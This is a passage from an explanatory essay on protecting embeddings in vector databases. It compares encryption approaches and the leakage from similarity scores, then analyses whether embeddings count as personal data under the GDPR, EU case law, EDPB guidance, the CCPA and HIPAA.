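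Encryption also means the host can't use an index to speed up search. It can't tell which vectors are close to the query, so it has to compare the query with all of them. With a million embeddings of 768 numbers each, a single query takes 768 million encrypted multiplications, although the software can do many of them at once. This may be acceptable for searching a few thousand legal files, but it is hardly practical for a busy chatbot.

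### Encryption that preserves distances

The secret rotation described earlier is the simplest kind of distance-preserving encryption. The host can run its usual index at almost its usual speed, but it can also see which records are near-duplicates, how the collection clusters, and which records match each query. If it learns what one record contains, it also knows roughly what the neighbouring records are about.

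Some variants also multiply the vectors by a secret number, but *Shadow Queries* points out that anyone can undo this by scaling the vectors back to length 1. Others shift each vector slightly at random so that distances are only approximately preserved, which again means choosing between too little noise to protect the text and so much that search stops working. None of these methods hides as much as ordinary encryption.

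### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory, often called an enclave, that the machine's owner can't read. The chip signs a fingerprint of the program, and the customer checks that fingerprint before sending the key. The vectors are unencrypted inside the enclave, so the search can use a normal index and avoids the overhead of encrypted arithmetic.

The customer now has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program instead of the host. The host can still observe how long a search takes and sometimes which parts of memory it touches. An index makes this worse, because a question about leukaemia leads the search to different parts of memory than a question about parking. Programs can hide the pattern by touching much more memory than they need, but this slows them down.

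| Method | What the host can still see | Whom the customer must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk encryption | Everything while the database runs | The host | Very little |
| Distance-preserving encryption | Similarities, clusters and matches | Whoever holds the secret | Little, but weak against leaked pairs |
| Homomorphic encryption | Number and timing of queries | Whoever holds the key | Large files and slow searches |
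| Trusted hardware | Timing and some memory patterns | The chip maker and the program's authors | Special hardware and careful programming |

### What the search results give away

All four methods return correct results to authorized users, and those results can reveal the vectors. If the system reports exact similarity scores, each score is the dot product of the query vector and the stored vector. A user who knows the encoder can compute the query vector, so each score gives them one linear equation in the stored vector's unknown numbers. They can solve for all 768 numbers if they get scores for the same record from 768 queries whose vectors are linearly independent. They can then invert the vector as they would a stolen one, without breaking the encryption.

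Returning documents without scores blocks this attack, and limiting the number of queries makes slower versions of it harder. Rounding the scores helps less, because a user can make up for the lost precision by sending more queries.

The host may also learn from the documents the customer requests after the search. If the customer asks the same host for document 4,471, the host sees the request, however well the search was protected. It can count how often people open each document and see which ones they open together. Keeping the documents on the customer's own machines avoids this.

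### Measures that don't need unreadable vectors

Tsai and colleagues warn against treating protected embeddings as a substitute for access controls. UpGuard found Chroma databases that it could read without a login, which supports their warning. Turning on authentication would have protected the databases' operators better than any choice of ε, without affecting their search results.

Access control also limits what legitimate users can extract. Most applications need only the matching documents, so the operator can refuse to return vectors. An account that suddenly requests thousands of records, or sends long runs of unrelated queries, is worth blocking until someone reviews it. A support worker who handles one region's tickets doesn't need to search tickets from other regions.

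Even with filters and namespaces, a bug can search the wrong customer's records. If each customer has a separate database with its own key, the same bug returns data that the software can't decrypt. Separate databases cost more to run and are easiest to justify for a few large customers with sensitive text, such as hospitals.

Deleting vectors that are no longer needed limits what a later intruder can steal. A clinic that needs to search only the last two years of notes, for example, can delete the older vectors. But ordinary deletion can leave copies in files, replicas and backups. If the operator has encrypted each customer's data under its own key, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once. This works only if no copy of the key survives, and it doesn't protect vectors that someone has already taken in readable form.

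## Whether the law treats embeddings as personal data

EU data protection law applies to embeddings only if they are personal data. If they are, a clinic may have to delete them when a patient asks, report their theft and restrict where it sends them. The law doesn't mention embeddings, and the two leading court rulings concerned IP addresses and written comments. Those rulings suggest that whether embeddings are personal data depends partly on who holds them. For a company that still has the source text, they almost certainly are.

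### The EU test

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Under Recital 26, part of its explanatory introduction, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time and the available technology. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A processor, such as a hosting company, handles data on the controller's behalf.

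The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, splits the test into two questions in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026): whether the information relates to a person and, if so, whether someone can identify that person. The public could comment on the draft until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The guidelines don't bind courts or discuss embeddings.

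Information can relate to a person through its content, its purpose or its effect. A medical record relates to the patient through its content. The value of a house relates to the owner through its purpose if an official uses it to set the owner's tax. Location data that a taxi firm collects to plan routes can relate to the drivers through their effect, because they also show when each driver takes a break. The EDPB adds that information may relate to someone even if the link only appears after further processing. The fact that nobody can read a vector is therefore a weak argument that it isn't about a patient.

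Identifying someone means distinguishing them from others so that they can be treated differently. This doesn't require a name. In one of the EDPB's examples, many people on a street wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one does both, so "the person in a black suit walking a dog" identifies that person. "The only heart specialist for children in Norbridge" also identifies someone without naming them.

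The risk of identification doesn't have to be zero for data to be anonymous, but it must be insignificant in practice. The EDPB warns against assuming that a holder has no motive to identify anyone, because motives change and people also identify others by accident.

### Breyer and EDPS v SRB

In *Breyer* (2016), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered whether dynamic IP addresses, which internet providers assign to customers temporarily, are personal data. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, had objected to government websites storing visitors' IP addresses. The government couldn't tell who had used an address, but the internet provider could.

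The Court held that data can be personal even if no single organisation has all the information needed to identify someone. It also held that a means of identifying someone is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it, or if it takes so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant. German law appeared to let the government get the provider's information through the authorities, for example after a cyberattack. If so, the addresses were personal data in the government's hands too.

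The second case, *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), followed the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the key linking the two. The SRB hadn't told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would receive their comments, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that it should have.

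The Court held that a personal opinion relates to its author. It rejected the EDPS's argument that pseudonymised data are always personal data for everyone, so the data may be anonymous for a recipient with no realistic way to identify the authors. But it judged the duty to inform people from the SRB's perspective at the time of collection. Because the SRB could identify the authors then, it had to name Deloitte as a recipient, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

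Neither ruling settles whether embeddings are personal data. The comments in *SRB* were readable, but linking them to the people who wrote them required a separate key. An embedding is unreadable but contains the information itself, so someone who has the encoder may need nothing else from the original holder to recover it.

### Three holders of the same vectors

In the earlier example, a clinic stores each vector beside a patient number and sends the table to a hosting company. The vectors are personal data for the clinic because it computed each one from a note about a patient and can look up that patient's name without inverting the vector.

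A hosting company that has only the vectors and patient numbers could rely on *SRB* to argue that it can't identify anyone. The EDPB rejects this argument for processors, which are companies that process information on a controller's behalf. It considers whether the controller can identify people, because controllers could otherwise escape the GDPR by outsourcing. In its example, a retailer sends customer records to an agency for analysis, and the records are personal data for both. On this view, the clinic's vectors are personal data for the host too. The EDPB bases this rule on the purpose of the GDPR and doesn't cite a ruling that decided the point, so a court could still disagree.

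A recipient that acts independently is in a better position. In another of the EDPB's examples, a hospital gives a research institute excerpts from patient records that don't identify anyone by themselves. The institute decides for itself how to use them, so the EDPB would assess what the institute can do. If the institute received vectors instead, it couldn't rely on its staff not knowing how to invert them, because the EDPB also counts techniques that a recipient could easily hire someone else to carry out. A contract that forbids inversion would help somewhat, but the EDPB gives it less weight than a legal prohibition.

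A thief who can query the encoder can recover much of a short note for about a cent. If the note names the patient, the thief can identify them, so the vector is personal data in the thief's hands. Few thieves will comply with data protection law, so the practical question is whether the institute must consider the risk of theft before it calls its vectors anonymous.

The EDPB includes cybercriminals and rogue employees among the people who may matter when deciding whether data are anonymous. It assumes that people obey the law unless there is evidence of a concrete risk, such as weak security or earlier breaches. In one example, a media company wants to share data with a public authority but keeps the information needed to identify people on poorly protected servers. The data would be anonymous for the authority but not for hackers who intercepted them, because the hackers could probably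 also break into the servers. The company therefore improves its security before testing the data again. By the same reasoning, an operator who leaves a vector database open without a login could hardly dismiss theft as unlikely.

### Testing a collection of vectors

The EDPB offers three criteria for checking whether a dataset is anonymous:

- **No Record Isolation.** The data contain no unique combination of values that relates to a single person.
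- **No Linkage.** Nobody can connect a record to other data about the same person.
- **No Inference.** Nobody can use the data to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person.

Data that meet all three are anonymous. Data that fail one may still be anonymous, but the owner has to investigate further.

Embeddings of unscrubbed notes would probably fail all three tests. Nearly every vector is unique. Anyone with a copy of a note and access to the encoder can find the matching record, and a classifier may be able to infer the patient's disease.

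The third criterion excludes conclusions that someone could draw from general knowledge. To check whether an inference depends on a person's record, the EDPB suggests producing the data with and without that record and seeing whether the inference still works. This comparison is simple for stored embeddings. If the clinic leaves out Maria Lopez's note, her vector disappears, so whatever an attacker learned from that vector came from her data.

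An attack counts as effective only if its results are reliable enough for someone to act on, though they don't have to be perfect. The EDPB describes an attack that correctly infers one employee's salary but gives the attacker no way to tell which employee that is, and it doesn't consider that attack effective. This could help an institute whose encoder is secret, because an attacker who can't query the encoder may recover some names correctly without knowing which ones are correct.

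The EDPB treats a dataset as anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for everyone in it, so an attack that reliably identifies one person is enough to disqualify it. Unless the owner handles the risky records separately, the whole dataset then counts as containing personal data. A low average identification rate across thousands of vectors therefore doesn't help much if a few patients with unusual jobs remain identifiable.

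### What regulators have written about vectors and AI models

The Bavarian data protection commissioner (BayLfD) says that when documents contain personal data, their vectors generally remain personal data, because a similarity search allows conclusions about the underlying content. This position appears in *Anbindung eines RAG-Subsystems an ein KI-System mit Sprachmodell*, an undated guide for Bavarian public bodies that covers chatbots that look up documents and cites guidance from March 2026. The commissioner also tells public bodies to prevent reconstruction from the vector database.

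The statement is clear, but the commissioner gives the reason in half a sentence and doesn't distinguish between different holders of the embeddings. The reasoning applies easily to a public body that runs its own searches, but it is less convincing for someone who has the vectors without the encoder or the text.

Regulators have written much more about whether AI models contain personal data than about embeddings. In Opinion 28/2024 (December 2024), the EDPB concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, because personal information can remain in their parameters in mathematical form. The EDPS's *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025) summarises the test for anonymity. The likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, must both be insignificant. The EDPS expects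 most models to need a thorough evaluation.

The Hamburg data protection authority had taken a different view in a July 2024 discussion paper. It argued that storing a large language model doesn't involve processing personal data, because the model contains only fragments of words and mathematical relationships between them. Unlike the IP addresses in *Breyer*, it said, those fragments don't point to particular people. It also argued that extracting training data may take disproportionate effort, and that producing a correct fact about someone doesn't prove that the model stored it. It accepted that the GDPR applies to personal data that users put into a system or get out of it.

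Some writers doubt that converting text to embeddings makes much difference to whether it counts as personal data. Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), staff of Germany's federal data protection authority, explain in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* that text enters training as embeddings and not word for word. When in doubt, they still assume that the training material contains personal data. Ted, a privacy researcher, argues in *Answering the BfDI's questions on personal data in LLMs* that successful extraction attacks show that obfuscation isn't a reliable safeguard. He would treat language models like any other database that contains personal data.

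Both positions concern models, so they apply only partly to stored embeddings. The test in Opinion 28/2024 fits quite well, because direct extraction corresponds roughly to inversion, and obtaining data through queries corresponds to similarity search. The case for treating embeddings as personal data is also stronger than the case for models, because a model mixes what it learned from millions of texts, while the clinic computes each vector from one note and stores it in its own row, often with a patient number.

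Hamburg's argument is much weaker for vector databases. It depends on the model having no separate entry for each person, while a vector database may have 50 entries for one patient. The point about disproportionate effort still holds for long notes embedded with a private encoder, but not for short notes embedded with a publicly available one. The authority could maintain its paper's main argument without treating stored vectors as anonymous.

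### The case for each answer

A lawyer could argue that embeddings are personal data because the legal definition covers "any information", whatever its format. A clinic keeps vectors because they preserve the meaning of its notes. If they preserve enough meaning to find every patient with diabetes, it would be odd to claim that they contain no information about those patients. The lawyer would add that inverting embeddings takes few resources, and that the assessment has to allow for reasonably foreseeable advances in technology. The EDPB expects AI agents in particular to reduce the time and cost of identifying people. If the risk of identification becomes significant again, data that had become anonymous are once more personal data.

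The argument that embeddings aren't personal data is strongest when an independent institute receives vectors of long notes that a clinic has scrubbed and stripped of patient numbers. In this scenario, the clinic runs a private encoder that the institute can't query, and no texts have leaked with their vectors. The institute might recover a topic or a diagnosis, but it would have no realistic way to tell whose it was. After *SRB*, the clinic's ability to identify the patients wouldn't by itself make the data personal for the institute. The legal test covers only means reasonably likely to be used, so the mere possibility of a better future attack isn't enough.

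I find nothing in *SRB* to defeat that argument on those facts, but few companies are in that position.

The argument is also weaker if the institute is likely to pass the vectors to someone who has the encoder. The EDPB interprets *SRB* to mean that the vectors would then be personal data for that recipient and, indirectly, for the institute.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that can't identify the person with the means it is reasonably likely to use, which resembles the position in *SRB*. The information also wouldn't become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. An institute without the encoder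 could therefore treat its vectors as anonymous even if it planned to send them to a company that had the encoder.

In a joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the change, which they considered inconsistent with the Court's rulings and likely to significantly narrow the concept of personal data. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that they also wanted the definition to describe what personal data is "instead of what it is not".

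Member state governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, began removing the new definition from their drafts in February 2026. The D9+ business federations (2026), from 11 countries, asked the Council to keep the definition because they saw it as one of the package's most important simplifications. The digital rights group EDRi welcomed its removal in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticizes the Council's approach for relying on authorities that have already interpreted the GDPR very broadly.

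The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Negotiations can start once the European Parliament has agreed on its own position. Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting that position, also opposes changing the definition (Tar, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*, 2026). Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy (noyb, *Ranking*, 2026), so the outcome isn't certain. The existing definition applies for now and will probably survive.

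The EDPB has also been revising its guidelines on pseudonymisation, which it first published as a draft in January 2025. Its *Report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation of 12 December 2025* (2026) describes an event it held to hear views on both sets of guidelines in the light of *SRB*.

### Access and erasure

People have a right to a copy of their personal data, and the Court of Justice has held that the copy must be intelligible. Sending a patient an embedding as a list of 1,536 numbers would hardly meet that standard. A clinic that still has the note can provide the note, explain that it also keeps an embedding, and name the hosting company as a recipient.

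The request is harder to answer if only the vector remains and the clinic can't tell whose it is. The EDPS explains that under the rules for EU institutions, which closely resemble the GDPR here, a controller doesn't have to collect extra information just to answer requests. But if the person supplies information that makes identification possible, the controller must deal with the request. For example, a patient could supply a copy of an old letter, which the clinic could embed to look for the matching vector.

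A patient who has the right to have a note erased would normally have the right to have its embedding erased too. *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), from the conference of German data protection authorities (DSK), points out that information in a vector database is easy to update, delete and disclose, unlike information that a language model has learned. A company that has recorded which vectors came from which document therefore can't easily claim that erasure is technically difficult.

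Deleting the text but keeping its vector may not be enough, because the vector may still reveal what the text said. In its advice on AI models, the EDPS says that a controller that erases someone's training data doesn't have to alter the models built from that data unless a model contains the data or someone can use the model to infer it. Applied to embeddings, that exception would cover a vector from which an attacker can recover a name or a diagnosis. The case is even clearer if a patient number is stored beside the vector.

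A company could argue that it has anonymised the note by deleting everything except the vector. It would have to show that the remaining risk is insignificant, which would be difficult for a short note embedded with a public encoder. The EDPB also points out that anonymising data is itself processing that needs a legal basis. It expects controllers to document and test the process, and not to call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable. Deleting the vector along with the text is usually much simpler.

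### Breaches, transfers and sensitive data

After a breach of personal data, a controller has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A processor must inform the controller without undue delay, so if a thief copies the clinic's vectors from the host, the host has to tell the clinic even if nobody has inverted them.

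Under the GDPR, an organization doesn't have to tell individuals about a data breach if encryption or a similar measure has made the data unintelligible to the thief. Embedding a note is unlikely to qualify, because it involves no secret key and anyone who opens an account can use many of the encoders. The clinic would have a stronger case if it had encrypted the vectors and the thief hadn't taken the key.

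A breach can also change the status of data that a company had reasonably considered anonymous. The EDPB discusses incidents that expose information the company's assessment relied on. For embeddings, this could be a secret rotation applied to the vectors, a private encoder, or a few thousand texts with their vectors. The company would then have to reassess the vectors and decide whether it must notify anyone, even if someone stole the vectors months earlier.

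The GDPR restricts sending personal data outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). A controller needs a legal basis for the transfer, such as a Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately, or approved contract terms. A clinic that stores its vectors with a host outside the area should assume that these rules cover them. An independent recipient that can't identify anyone might argue that it receives no personal data, but the EDPB expects the sender to keep meeting its own obligations if the data are personal for the sender. If the clinic uses an encoder run by a company outside the area, it sends that company the full text of each note, so the transfer rules apply whether or not the vectors are personal data.

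The GDPR also gives extra protection to certain categories of data, including health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Controllers may process such data only under specific exceptions, such as explicit consent or the provision of health care. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that this protection extends to data that reveal such facts indirectly. In that case, the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation. The protection would also seem to cover an embedding from which a classifier can infer diabetes, even if the note never named the disease.

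Mixing sensitive and ordinary text can extend these rules to the whole collection. The EDPB cites a ruling against Meta under which a dataset containing both kinds of data counts as sensitive if the controller can't process the parts separately. A company that embeds all its support tickets together may therefore need an exception for all of them because some customers mentioned an illness. Keeping the tickets that mention an illness in a separate database would avoid this.

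### California and HIPAA

California's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, covers information that a business could reasonably link, directly or indirectly, to a particular consumer or household. An amendment in force since January 2025 clarifies that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as compressed or encrypted files and AI systems that can output personal information. The amendment doesn't name embeddings, but it makes it hard to argue that a list of numbers falls outside the law because of its format.

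California also exempts de-identified information, which nobody can reasonably use to infer information about a particular consumer or otherwise link to one. The business must take reasonable measures to keep the information de-identified, publicly commit not to re-identify it, and require recipients by contract to do the same. Embeddings that reveal a person's attributes could fail this test even if nobody can reconstruct the original text. Much medical information falls outside this law because separate health privacy laws cover it.

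HIPAA's alternative to the Safe Harbor list requires a qualified expert to determine that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the information, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and results. The US health department sets no numerical threshold for "very small". Some experts limit their determination to a fixed period because technology and available data change.

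Expert determination suits embeddings better than a list of identifiers does, since an expert can test inversion and attribute inference on the hospital's own vectors. Like *SRB*, it takes account of who will receive the data. The two tests could still produce different results, because an American expert can focus on the anticipated recipient. A determination made for a research partner doesn't necessarily cover someone who steals the vectors. A European hospital that relied on the expert's report would also have to consider anyone else reasonably likely to obtain them.
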